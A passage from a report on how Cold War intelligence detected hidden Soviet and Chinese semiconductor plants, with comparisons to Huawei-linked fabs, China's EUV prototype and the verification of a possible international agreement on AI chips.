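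Interpreters often used the label "fabrication" for plants they could describe but whose purpose they could not determine. Precise measurements did not necessarily help. The CIA's *Yen-liang Fabrication Plant Yen-liang, China* (1963) records one workshop as 270 by 125 feet but lists two other buildings at the site as unidentified.

Construction years later could reveal a plant's purpose. The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which studied overhead photographs for the CIA and the armed forces, had listed a site near Chin-cheng in Shanxi province as "Fabrication Industry". The site's six modern workshops could have belonged to almost any light industry. In NPIC's *Chin-cheng Probable Aircraft Engine Test Facility, China* (1977), interpreters changed their minds because builders had started on four unusual structures in a ravine about 500 metres from the workshops. The structures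 had vertical exhaust ports and looked like test cells for aircraft engines.

A radar plant in the hills about 22 kilometres north-east of Zunyi, in Guizhou, had two manufacturing areas linked by tunnels. According to NPIC's *Duanzeguo (Tuan-tse-kou) Radar Production Plant* (1980), interpreters first saw the plant in the early 1970s, when construction was well advanced. In August 1977 they spotted a probable guidance radar for anti-aircraft missiles in its test area. Two years later they counted five bases for such radars and concluded that series production had probably begun. They judged that the plant could make 10 to 12 radars a year.

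Zunyi is better evidence than Peng Hsien of what photographs can reveal, but the interpreters may have had help from earlier work. NPIC had issued a report on Zunyi's strategic industry in 1975, so someone may have suspected what the plant made before a radar appeared. One of the plant's two manufacturing areas, with 22,541 square metres of floor space, never had a radar or other electronic equipment standing outside. If the whole plant had made only circuits for radars, workers would have tested them indoors, and there would have been no outdoor test area to identify the plant by.

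Adding a new activity to a known site did not always conceal it either. The CIA's *New Radar Repair Facility at Chihfang Ordnance Repair and Ammo Plant China* (1969) describes five workshops and two drive-through assembly buildings that interpreters had spotted inside an older weapons plant south of Wuhan. But the radar facility had its own buildings, partly fenced, and a production line inside one of the old workshops would have been much harder to see.

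Interpreters could miss a site because too few people were looking, but once they found it, they could use archived photographs to reconstruct its history. After identifying a storage depot near Guiyang, they went back through earlier pictures and found that construction had been visible in December 1962, according to NPIC's *Storage Complex Kuei-yang, China*.

### Informants, publications, components and trade

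NPIC's *Melekess Reactor Development Site Atomic Energy Facilities USSR* (1970) shows how much other sources could add to photographs. Melekess was a Soviet nuclear research centre near the Volga. Interpreters assigned names, fuels and power ratings to individual reactor buildings by combining their photographs with Soviet news reports, technical journals and an article by French journalists who had visited Soviet scientists. A scientist who had defected said he had worked there with uranium dioxide, which he believed was reactor fuel, and his account helped them label one long building a possible fuel factory. They could be this specific partly because the Soviet press wrote about the site with some pride. They would have had far less to work with at a chip plant that no newspaper mentioned.

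Informants mattered most for places that did not stand out from the air. Filipp Staros's design bureau in Leningrad, Post Office Box 155, employed more than 800 people and made semiconductors on pilot lines. It occupied a wing of the Dom Sovetov, a huge Stalin-era office building, so a photo interpreter would have seen offices.

A Harvard historian, not an intelligence officer, identified Staros and Berg as the missing Americans Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr. Kuchment, who had trained as a physicist in the Soviet Union, was interviewing émigré scientists in about 1982 when several mentioned two successful Americans. According to his official biography, Staros had graduated from a university in Toronto, but no university there had any record of him. After nearly 18 months of searching, Kuchment read a review of a book about the Rosenberg spy case. The review mentioned friends of the Rosenbergs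 who had vanished, probably behind the Iron Curtain, and he found Sarant's name in the book itself.

He obtained a snapshot of Sarant from Sarant's sister and showed it to the physicist Philip Morrison, who recognised his old neighbour from Cornell University. Eric Firdman, who had worked for Staros, hesitated over the same picture until someone drew a small moustache on it, and then insisted it was his former boss. Sarant and Staros both had four brothers and a father called George, and both had helped build a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. But their birthdays did not match.

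Identifying Berg as Barr was easier after that, because Barr, a close friend of Sarant's, had disappeared in the same year. An American computer expert had also met Berg at a conference in Tashkent in 1976 and noticed his New York accent. Berg said he was South African and had picked it up from American friends in Johannesburg.

This was good detective work, but it came after Staros's death in 1979 and long after his bureau was most influential, in the 1960s. It relied on people who happened to emigrate, and a state that kept its engineers at home would have produced few such sources. Informants can still be very valuable to inspectors, who cannot, however, count on finding one while a plant is still running.

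Foreigners saw the plants' products before they met the people who worked there. American and British reviewers examined Staros's K-200 computer, which used some of the first Soviet chips, and thought it well engineered and surprisingly up to date, though not innovative. When a Soviet pilot flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976, American specialists took it apart and found vacuum tubes in its electronics. Examining a single computer or aircraft can show what engineers were able to make, or chose to use, but not how many more the factories could supply.

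Visitors could judge quality for themselves, but they usually saw only the factories their hosts wanted to show. The Japanese traveller whose recollections the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan published visited a semiconductor factory in Shanghai in 1980 and found it still making mainly transistors, on Chinese machines. He could not have inferred from this what the plants hidden in the valleys were doing. Word of a hidden plant could also leak out by chance, if the retired worker's story of a Japanese report on Base 083 is true.

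Trade records showed what a country could not make well enough itself. The Soviet trade handbook for 1965 listed about 23 million foreign-exchange roubles spent over two years on imported electronics production equipment, and the CIA believed that such imports had been negligible before 1962. But a sales record did not show where a machine ended up, and China kept that secret effectively by refusing to tell its suppliers.

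### The Soviet industry in two equations

The CIA had no hope of counting every Soviet electronics factory and adding up what each produced. For a conference in late 1966, the CIA (1966) instead worked out the size of the industry from numbers that Soviet officials had let slip. The government had published no figures for vacuum tubes or semiconductors since 1961, but it still gave totals for machine building and metalworking, the larger sector to which electronics belonged. This sector had produced goods worth 19.8 billion roubles in 1956 and 61.0 billion in 1965. An official had also written that the share of electronics in the total rose by 8 percentage points over those years. If x is the output of electronics in 1956 and y its output in 1965, both in billions of roubles, then

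y ÷ 61.0 = x ÷ 19.8 + 0.08

Published growth figures supplied the second equation. Output had grown 1.48 times from 1956 to 1958, and the government had announced that it would then quadruple by 1965. Multiplying the two gives

y = 5.92 × x

The solution is x ≈ 1.7 and y ≈ 10.2. The analysts then reduced the 1965 figure to 7.3 billion roubles, mainly to avoid counting a component twice, once when it left its factory and again inside a finished radar. They converted this to $10.5 billion, about 60 per cent of American output.

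The estimate depends heavily on the fourfold growth in output, which the analysts called their only assumption. That growth was a target, and they had only indirect signs that the industry had met it. If output had tripled after 1958, as the original plan intended, the same equations would put it at 15.9 billion roubles in 1965 instead of 10.2 billion. The estimate rises because a sector that grows more slowly must start out larger to gain the same 8 points of share.

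CIA analysts calculated military production by subtraction. Civilian electronics came to about $2.7 billion, which left $7.8 billion, or 74 per cent, for weapons, space and research. Any error in the total therefore carried over in full to the military figure. If the true total had been a fifth lower, the military part would have shrunk by more than a quarter. The analysts had one check, which was to count known military equipment and price it. An earlier estimate of 9.5 billion roubles had implied more military electronics than this method could explain, which was one reason they cut the total.

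Even if the total was right, it measured the value of what factories delivered, not how well the products worked. The analysts attributed the industry's fast growth partly to its modest technical demands, because they thought it needed little capital and could train workers quickly. That may have been true of tubes and simple transistors, but chips soon made it wrong. The analysts also expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in the value of military electronics by 1970. Yet the agency's later studies of the Soviet lag found serious weaknesses in quality and volume.

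### Chinese computing in 1972

The CIA's *China* (1972), a memorandum on computers, had less official data to draw on. It put Chinese production that year at no more than 70 machines, compared with more than 1,000 in the Soviet Union and 20,000 in the United States in 1971. Probably fewer than 1,000 computers were running in China. The country had bought about 50 of them abroad over the previous eight years, for some $20 million, mostly to process data that its own machines could not handle well.

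The analysts had identified seven computer factories: three in Beijing, two in Shanghai and one each in Tianjin and Chongqing. They also knew some of the machines in detail. The most advanced prototype, Model 111, contained 15,000 chips of four kinds, and the most complex kind had only five transistors. The analysts wrote that China could make chips only on a laboratory scale, and that quality control seemed to be the main obstacle to making more.

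Later evidence largely supports that judgement. Shandong province reported making 800 chips in 1972, and at that rate it would have needed almost 19 years to supply one Model 111. Wang Shouwu's comparison with a single Japanese factory in 1977 also supports it, even if he exaggerated. The analysts may have been a little too pessimistic about Beijing and Shanghai, which made far more chips than Shandong, but they were right that volume and quality were the problem.

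Their list of places was less complete. It included the seven factories and prototype workshops at two research institutes and a university, but not the 771 Institute, which built missile computers. The memorandum also didn't name the Yongchuan institute or any of the interior's chip factories. The omission of the chip factories means little, because the subject was computers and the analysts assumed that other factories supplied the parts. The omission of the 771 Institute matters more, though the CIA may have covered missile computers in a more secret document, as this one was classified only as confidential, a fairly low level. The analysts judged the state of Chinese technology well without, as far as the memorandum shows, knowing where much of the specialised work was done.

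Estimates of this kind would have been of limited use for enforcing an agreement. An estimate of a country's industry can be right overall even if it misses one good laboratory, but a single working plant that inspectors overlook may be the violation they need to find.

### The plants nobody knows about

All of these cases are known because somebody eventually wrote about them. Historians know about Krasnoyarsk-26 because Russia acknowledged it, and about the radar plant near Zunyi because the United States declassified a report. A plant that foreign analysts never found and its own government never mentioned would not appear in either country's public records. Counting known successes and failures therefore cannot give the share of hidden plants that intelligence found. The count could overstate that share by missing such plants, or understate it, since the CIA may still be withholding its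 best identifications to protect their sources.

Historians could get closer to an answer by starting from the plants instead of the intelligence files. China has since published the names, code numbers and rough locations of many Third Front factories, for reasons unrelated to whether the CIA knew about them. A researcher could find each listed site on a modern map, then look for it in the reports American interpreters wrote at the time. The researcher would record separately when interpreters first saw each factory, when they said what it made, and whether they estimated its output correctly.

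Two of the interior's chip factories were in Gansu province, Yonghong (number 749, founded in 1969) in Qin'an county and Tianguang at nearby Tianshui, so the province allows a small test of what American interpreters could identify from photographs. NPIC's *Kansu Province China* (1974), which uses older spellings of place names, summarises what photographs had shown up to November 1973. Its inventory includes two "fabrication complexes" about eight kilometres apart at Chin-an (Qin'an), and several plants around Tianshui with names such as "light industry" and "fabrication".

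One of the Chin-an complexes may well be Factory 749, but the inventory does not identify it as such, and other factories in the county could fit just as well. The 63 entries in the inventory's "Electronics" section are radar sites, radio stations and a space-tracking facility, not factories. If the match is right, interpreters found the building within about four years of the factory's founding but did not record that it made chips, though they might have known more than they put in a summary of this kind.

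Counting only the sites that the inventory calls "unidentified" would understate how much interpreters did not know. NPIC described only three facilities in Gansu as unidentified, all of them underground, but it listed 32 of the 90 industrial sites under general fabrication and manufacturing and another 14 under general industry. Interpreters seem to have treated a site as identified once they could say that it was a factory, and they knew little more than that about roughly half of the province's industrial sites.

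Such broad labels make false matches easy, so a proper test would need exact positions. The interpreters usually gave coordinates, and the ruins of many Third Front plants are still visible. The test should also include similar valleys that never had a factory, to see how often the method produces a match by chance.

Guizhou would be the best place to start, because the twenty or so factories of Base 083 mostly stood in separate valleys. Suppose that interpreters had a one in four chance of missing any given plant. The chance that they would nevertheless have found all twenty is

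0.75^20 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 per cent. A complete set of matches would therefore be strong evidence that they missed fewer than one in four. (The calculation treats each plant as a separate trial, which is generous, since one clear day over Kaili could have exposed ten valleys at once.) Hubei would make a useful second case. The CIA's *Developments in Hupeh Province, China* reviews photographs from the last three months of 1972, the year in which Factory 4504 formally opened on its hillside near Nanzhang.

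Even a perfect score in Guizhou would apply only to plants that brought new roads, new housing and hundreds of newcomers to a farming valley. City plants such as Yaguang in Chengdu need a separate test of whether anyone had picked out the right building from the others in the district.

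## Secrecy and interior siting in China's chip industry today

The Chinese chip plants that American politicians now call clandestine stand in large coastal cities, where anyone can photograph them. Their owners may be hiding a business relationship with Huawei, a Shenzhen company that makes phones and telecommunications equipment and designs AI chips. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, so American firms need a licence to deal with it. A Chinese chipmaker that wants American machines therefore has good reason not to look like part of Huawei. But it can't hide its plant from the companies that sell it those machines, since they have to deliver and install them. Hiding who owns a plant also doesn't break any agreement, whereas an undeclared fab would.

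### The plants linked to Huawei

In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, alleged that Huawei was building a secret chip manufacturing network. According to Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network*, the association said that Huawei had started making chips the year before, had bought at least two existing plants and was developing three more. The association put the Chinese government's support at about $30 billion. Some of its members compete with Huawei, so the claim needed independent evidence.

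A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) to the American commerce secretary named SwaySure and Pengxinxu in Shenzhen and SiEn in Qingdao as apparent members of the network. The letter describes SwaySure as run by former Huawei executives and controlled by an investment company that the city of Shenzhen owns. The same investment company controlled PXW, a chipmaker that Washington put on the Entity List in 2022. The letter is not well sourced, which limits its value as evidence. For SwaySure's links to Huawei, it cites two pages on the Chinese website Baidu, one from a discussion forum and one from a question-and-answer service. It also cites Bloomberg's reporting, which included visits to the sites.

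Seven weeks later the Commerce Department put all three companies on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) states that the companies posed a "significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to make advanced chips in China. A committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote if there is reasonable cause to believe that such a risk exists. The listing is therefore an official judgement about risk and does not establish that Huawei owns or runs the plants.

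The Financial Times went further in May 2025, identifying three plants in Guanlan, on the edge of Shenzhen, and naming Huawei as the main force behind them. It relied on people familiar with the plants, visits near the sites and satellite pictures, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes the pictures as showing a huge complex built since 2022. Huawei reportedly ran one plant, for phone processors and its Ascend AI chips. SwaySure and SiCarrier, a maker of chipmaking equipment, ran the other two. Huawei denied links to both companies, but industry experts said it supported them with money, staff and technology, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*.

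Other observers disagreed about which companies ran the plants in the same district. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, cited sources who thought that the plant the Financial Times had called Huawei's probably belonged to SwaySure. It also reported a satellite analysis by the Korean publication The Elec, which attributed three fabs to SwaySure. In the 1970s, American photo interpreters could often measure a factory without learning what it made. In this case everyone agreed that the buildings were chip plants, but the images could not show which company ran them.

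The equipment makers' sales records are better evidence, at least for the existence of the plants. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, uses data obtained from the five leading makers, based in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five between 2022 and 2024. The existence, location and general function of these plants can hardly have been secret from their suppliers. The sales were not necessarily illegal, since the United States added the three companies to the Entity List only in December 2024, and the committee accused no equipment maker of breaking the law.

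The committee also wrote that Huawei directs a "clandestine network" of fabs, but the sales data show only who bought the machines. According to ownership records, Shenzhen's state assets commission owns SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiCarrier. Huawei may control the plants through loyal managers, or the city may be building up a local chip industry with Huawei as adviser and main customer. The former Huawei executives and the shared owner are consistent with either explanation. The difference may matter little to an American export official, because the chips could end up in Huawei's products in both cases.

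Some Chinese companies also hide their customers. Kharon, an American research company, examined the prospectus of MaxOne, which makes products for testing chips. For three years in a row, more than a third of MaxOne's sales had gone to a "Company B", described only as a world-renowned chip designer. Kharon found similar disguises in other companies' filings and thinks Huawei may be the customer behind them. Hmaidi argues in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* that American restrictions have made China's progress harder to follow, because a firm that reports a success risks drawing attention to its suppliers.

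Output is the least certain matter, and outsiders seem to have had no reliable count of Huawei's Ascend, the country's best-known AI chip. The committee's 2025 report quotes three estimates of how many Huawei would produce that year. The American government estimated no more than 200,000, press reports gave the equivalent of 250,000 of the most powerful model, and one analysis put the figure at 800,000. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The government's figure covers chips made in China, while the highest depends on a stockpile that a foundry may have supplied in breach of export controls. The analysis that gave the highest figure also expected production to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained short.

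In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) relayed reports that Huawei, SwaySure and the government were together building a large memory-chip plant in Shenzhen. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* notes that nobody had confirmed this independently and that many of the technical details came from a single account on X. SwaySure is a memory company, so it would be no surprise for it to run such a plant, but Huawei's role is again uncertain.

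### A toolmaker without a website

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group comes closer to secrecy of function. On 27 July 2026 the news site The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines. These machines print chips by shining deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water, and are a generation behind EUV. The next day Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as Aishengna, citing one unnamed source.

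Aishengna had been in the public company register since August 2023. It had registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and two state-owned shareholders, but it had no website and had published nothing about its work. Corporate and recruitment records showed that it shared an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography company affiliated with SiCarrier. A researcher who noticed the shared address could have guessed Aishengna's business, but would first have needed a reason to single it out from the many other companies in Shanghai.

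Aishengna's purpose therefore stayed out of the news for almost three years, but production had only just begun. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the 2026 figure with ASML's 130 a year. The machines were due to go to several large chipmakers, including SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, and with each delivery more people learn what the company does.

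Components can reveal a relationship that company records do not show. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was paying for the development of Chinese lithography equipment and pressing SMIC to use it. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the most important of these machines contained lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. If that is right, the lenses must have reached China inside ASML's machines or through someone who had access to them.

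### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* described a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers had finished it early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Most of this account comes from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. The Chinese government and Huawei did not respond to Reuters' questions.

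One veteran of ASML received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names. A second person confirmed the false cards, which were meant to hide the recruits' identities from other workers in the building. No one outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building, or even that they were there. At Huawei, which coordinates much of the effort, semiconductor teams often slept at work during the week and did not know what other teams were doing. Managers restricted phone use on the more sensitive jobs.

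The Soviet authorities had also given Staros and Berg false names, and outsiders took about 30 years to identify them. Hiding the identities of ASML's engineers would be much harder. They come from one company, know each other by sight and have former colleagues in the Netherlands who may wonder where they went. Huawei recruiters had been approaching Chinese employees of ASML since at least 2020, so people at the company knew that Huawei wanted their skills. ASML could do little in response, partly because European privacy laws limit how closely it can track former employees.

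The project left other public traces. A team at a Shanghai optics institute, led by ASML's former head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun advertised online for lithography researchers with "uncapped" salaries. The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that disguised the buyer. None of this proved that a prototype existed. The patents showed that Chinese scientists were working on EUV light, which was already public knowledge because a 2015 government roadmap had set a target of domestic EUV machines by 2030.

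The finished machine thus stayed out of the press for less than a year, and the programme behind it for about six years. Foreign governments may have known earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added the Shanghai and Changchun institutes to the US Entity List in January 2025. This is weak evidence that the US government had heard about the machine in Shenzhen, because both institutes do a great deal of other work in optics.

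It was people who revealed the prototype, and their motives are unknown. They may have been indiscreet or unhappy. They may also have had permission, since the story made American export controls look ineffective. In either case they disclosed the machine's existence, function and approximate location, but not its performance. Satellite pictures would have been of little use, because the machine stood inside an ordinary-sized building in a city full of factories. (A fab that used such machines would be far larger than one laboratory, and would have to keep running for years.)

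China became more open about EUV in the autumn of 2026. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement supports Reuters' general account but not its details about the laboratory. The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, publicly showed an EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. Nothing published connects it with the Shenzhen prototype.

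Langdao Silex's light source produces 15 watts, as Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports. ASML's production machines use around 250 watts or more. If everything else were equal, exposing a wafer with the Chinese source would take about 17 times as long:

250 ÷ 15 ≈ 17

The company expects to reach mass production of a light source in three to five years, but a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

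Announcements like this can mislead by overstating progress, whereas secrecy understates it. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China may want to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He recalled a Chinese lithography machine that drew attention a few years ago but that he had never heard of in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects need to show results. Start-ups also have reason to advertise their work to investors, while laboratories that depend on foreign parts have reason to keep quiet, so outsiders may hear most about the least important work.

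Forecasts for the Shenzhen machine differ partly because they concern different milestones. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years, and they could be right even if the Shenzhen machine meets either date. ASML had its first prototype in 2001 but says commercial chips came only in 2019. As of August 2026, James still described the Chinese machine as a prototype that had not produced chips.

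### The strategic hinterland

While chip companies were disguising their connections in Shenzhen, the Communist Party openly revived the idea of an industrial reserve in the interior. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee, resolved to "develop China's strategic hinterland and ensure backup plans for key industries" (South China Morning Post translation). The plenum was the third in a series, and its name is unrelated to the Third Front. The resolution names no provinces, but Chinese officials and commentators usually take the hinterland to mean Sichuan and its neighbours, including Chongqing and Guizhou.

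The hinterland sentence is also vague about chips. It appears in a section on securing supply chains, which puts integrated circuits first among the industries the party wants to strengthen. But the sentence does not specify which industries are "key" or what counts as a backup, which could be a spare factory, a second supplier or a stock of parts. A planner could reasonably read it as covering chipmaking, but it does not require anyone to build a fab in the mountains.

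In the passages of the resolution translated in Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary*, the party calls for more clusters of advanced manufacturing, not the dispersal that the mountain siting rule produced. Caixin's *Plenum Explained* (2024) lists secure supply chains among several aims, including more foreign trade and support for private business. Mao's planners wanted plants that could survive bombing, while today's planners seem more worried about losing access to foreign suppliers and markets. Some observers quoted by the South China Morning Post think the plan may also have a military purpose.

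Analysts disagree about how much the old programme and the new one have in common. One told the South China Morning Post that the new policy was in many ways a continuation of the Third Front. The Diplomat's *Having It Both Ways* (2024) sees a resemblance in the party's willingness to give up some efficiency for resilience. Both programmes make that trade-off, but the difference in scale matters. The Third Front dominated state investment for years, whereas the 2024 resolution gives the hinterland no budget.

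Development in Guizhou has so far had little to do with making chips. KrASIA's *Guizhou emerges as China's backup base* (2025) mentions investment in aviation, relocated factories and data infrastructure, which uses many chips but does not make them. The memory-chip maker CXMT has built its fabs in Beijing and Hefei and is planning more in Shanghai, according to MERICS, a German research institute. The plants linked to Huawei are in Shenzhen and Qingdao. Chipmakers evidently still prefer the richer east, even when they may want to keep their work secret.

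The new policy has none of the old secrecy. The party published it at once, and Guizhou uses it to attract investors. The state could still hide the function of a particular plant within this public programme. A new fab would be less conspicuous in Guizhou today than in 1966, because the province now has motorways, industrial parks and data centres, which also need large power and cooling systems. There is no public evidence that anyone has built a new fab there under the policy.

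Some of the first Third Front's electronics makers are still in business, and foreign governments know them by name. In January 2025, the United States added Chengdu Yaguang Electronics to the Entity List in the same rule as the two optics institutes. The company appears to be the successor of Yaguang, the semiconductor plant that the Fourth Ministry called Factory 970.

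## What carries over to a modern fab

In January 2026 the American memory-chip maker Micron broke ground on the first of four fabs near Syracuse, New York. It expects the four to cost about $100 billion and employ about 9,000 people. The project's environmental review, completed in 2025, estimates that they will eventually need about 16 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and 48 million gallons of water a day. As a rough guide, then, one advanced fab costs $25 billion, employs 2,250 people, and uses 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year and 12 million gallons of water a day. Fabs for AI processors are on a similar scale. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost all of them, budgeted $65 billion for its first three fabs in Arizona. Forkast, a news site, reports that a fab SpaceX, Tesla and Intel are planning in Texas would have 1,800 permanent employees and take its water from a reservoir.

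No Cold War plant left a full set of comparable figures, so the table combines several.

| | Cold War plants | One advanced fab | Lesson from the Cold War | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $66 million (Toshiba line, Wuxi) | About $25 billion | Large projects leave records | Stronger |
| Floor area | 5,000 m² clean workshop (Dongguang) | About 56,000 m² of clean room | New plants are visible from above | Stronger |
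| Electricity | No figure; a new supply for each valley | About 460 megawatts on average | Supply lines draw attention to a site | Stronger |
| Water | No figure | About 45,000 m³ a day | Supply lines draw attention to a site | Stronger |
| Staff | About 600 (Yuguang) | 1,800 to 2,250 | Newcomers make a site conspicuous | Weaker |
| Process steps | More than 200 (Kyushu, 1984) | More than 1,000 | Small faults add up to a low yield | Stronger |
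| Equipment suppliers | One company could sell a whole line | Dozens, but only ASML for EUV | Purchases show what a state cannot make | Stronger, until it makes its own tools |
| Outside servicing | Little; China often kept foreign installers out | Suppliers' engineers there all year | A finished plant can close its gates | No longer applies |

Cost alone would not stop a large state from building a hidden fab. The Third Front absorbed around 5 per cent of China's national output each year, while a $25 billion fab would take little more than 0.1 per cent of a year's output today. But keeping the fab secret would be harder, because even Factory 4504 left paperwork in many offices and a modern fab has far more contractors.

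Electricity use is probably the most useful physical clue. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, a large fab uses the same amount of power as 350,000 of them. However, aluminium smelters and the biggest data centres also use hundreds of megawatts, and such loads are becoming less unusual as data centres spread.

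Staff is the only row in which a modern plant is easier to overlook. Two thousand people who work in an industrial suburb go home at night, while Yuguang's workers had to live beside their plant in a farming valley.

The number of steps matters because losses compound. At a success rate of 99.9 per cent per step, 82 per cent of chips would survive 200 steps, but only 37 per cent would survive 1,000. At 99 per cent per step, about four in every 100,000 would survive 1,000 steps.

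Modern fabs depend on outside engineers in a way the earlier plants did not. In October 2022 the United States restricted American support for advanced Chinese fabs, and within days American toolmakers withdrew their staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker. The company kept producing and later brought out better chips, so a fab can survive the loss of its service engineers. But Yangtze Memory had already installed the machines and learned to run them with the suppliers' help.

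### Distance between process steps

Base 083's factories suffered from faulty materials and distant suppliers, whereas Zelenograd's engineers could walk over to the people who had made a bad batch. This suggests that dispersal cuts off the people working on one process step from those working on the others.

The lesson about dispersal applies even more strongly inside a fab. Wafers spend two or three months moving among hundreds of machines, carried in sealed boxes by overhead vehicles, and many return to the same machines dozens of times. Spreading this line over several valleys, as Third Front planners spread their factories, would ruin it.

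Dispersal works well between the main stages of production. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. Distance does little harm when transport is reliable, suppliers are competent and engineers can talk to each other. The Guizhou plants had none of these advantages, so their isolation probably hurt them more than distance did.

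A verifier can make use of the separate stages. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, and an advanced form of packaging to join the two. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three companies that make this memory, and they see no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. A state that wanted to make whole AI chips in secret might therefore have to hide three kinds of plant. If each had a 70 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance for all three would be

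0.7³ ≈ 0.34

or about a third. (The 70 per cent is invented, and the plants would share staff and suppliers, so the chances would not really be independent.) A state that already had an open memory industry might need to hide only the processor fab.

### Staff and machines from an existing fab

Third Front transfers devastated the Beijing Tube Factory's young semiconductor business. Would a secret fab do the same to its parent today?

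Moving staff to a secret fab would probably do less damage. By 2024 TSMC employed about 2,200 people in Arizona, of whom roughly half, or 1,100, came from Taiwan. They made up little more than 1 per cent of its workforce, and its Taiwanese fabs carried on as before. SMIC in China has around 20,000 employees, so a move of the same size would take about 5 per cent of them. That would hurt the company, particularly if the secret fab took the best engineers, but would not necessarily cripple it.

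The transfer would be more useful to a verifier as a clue. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They propose checking that these people are not working on covert national projects. A verifier who knew the normal staff of each declared fab could ask where fifty process engineers had gone. Former colleagues of the engineers who built the EUV prototype in Shenzhen could have asked the same question, but no outsider seems to have worked out from their absence where they had gone.

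Machines are even easier to miss. In Cold War China, only officials knew how many furnaces the Beijing Tube Factory was supposed to have. If an agreement listed the chipmaking machines at every declared fab, inspectors could check their own counts against the list.

The scarcity of experts may not last. Scher and Thiergart warn that highly capable AI systems might help a state find other ways to make chips, and AI already does a growing share of technical work. A secret fab would still need people to install and repair its machines, but it might need fewer people with twenty years of experience at a leading chipmaker.

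### Isolation and lag

The Chinese and Soviet chip industries both started a few years or less behind the leaders and ended far behind, as Wang Shouwu's comparison and Angstrem's memory chips showed.

The Chinese industry is again partly cut off, and the evidence on the effects is mixed. The US House Select Committee found that China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants, which the committee blames on weak chipmaking equipment. The committee favours tighter export controls, so it has a reason to emphasise their effect. SMIC, however, was making 7-nanometre processors without EUV machines by 2022, about four years after TSMC. An industry with a huge home market and experience of foreign machines can evidently keep its lag to a few years for some time, which neither Cold War industry managed.

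An undeclared fab might be less isolated than the Third Front plants and Soviet closed cities were. If it belonged to a country with a large legal chip industry, its engineers could train in declared fabs. They would still work under the kind of compartmentalization that made Soviet engineers repeat each other's work, because every call to an outside specialist would risk exposure.

Lag also makes the finished chips easier to find. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computing AI chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Someone using chips five years out of date would therefore need

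1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5

times as much electricity for the same work, and a correspondingly larger data centre.

But progress in software may more than cancel this. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls about threefold each year, which compounds to a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years. An agreement might slow this progress if it restricted research as well as chips. But it might also nearly halt progress at the leading chipmakers, which would make it easier for a secret fab to catch up. Soviet and Chinese engineers fell behind partly because Intel and Japanese firms kept improving their chips.

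Isolation is likely to keep a secret fab's chips behind the leading edge, but that is little reassurance unless the agreement also limits how useful older chips become.

### Location and function

American intelligence knew of Krasnoyarsk-26 years before it worked out what the site made, and image interpreters studying plants in Gansu could often tell only that they were factories. A large modern fab should be quicker to identify, because it has unusually big systems for cooling, gases and pure water, and commercial satellites now photograph most industrial districts regularly. Observers disagreed about who ran the plants in Guanlan, but none of them doubted that the plants made chips.

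However, those plants were not disguised as anything else. An evader would have more reason to choose an ordinary industrial park. The fab would then be more like Tomlinson's titanium plants inside old steelworks than a factory in a mountain valley. The Shenzhen prototype was also in a building with no outward sign that it was special.

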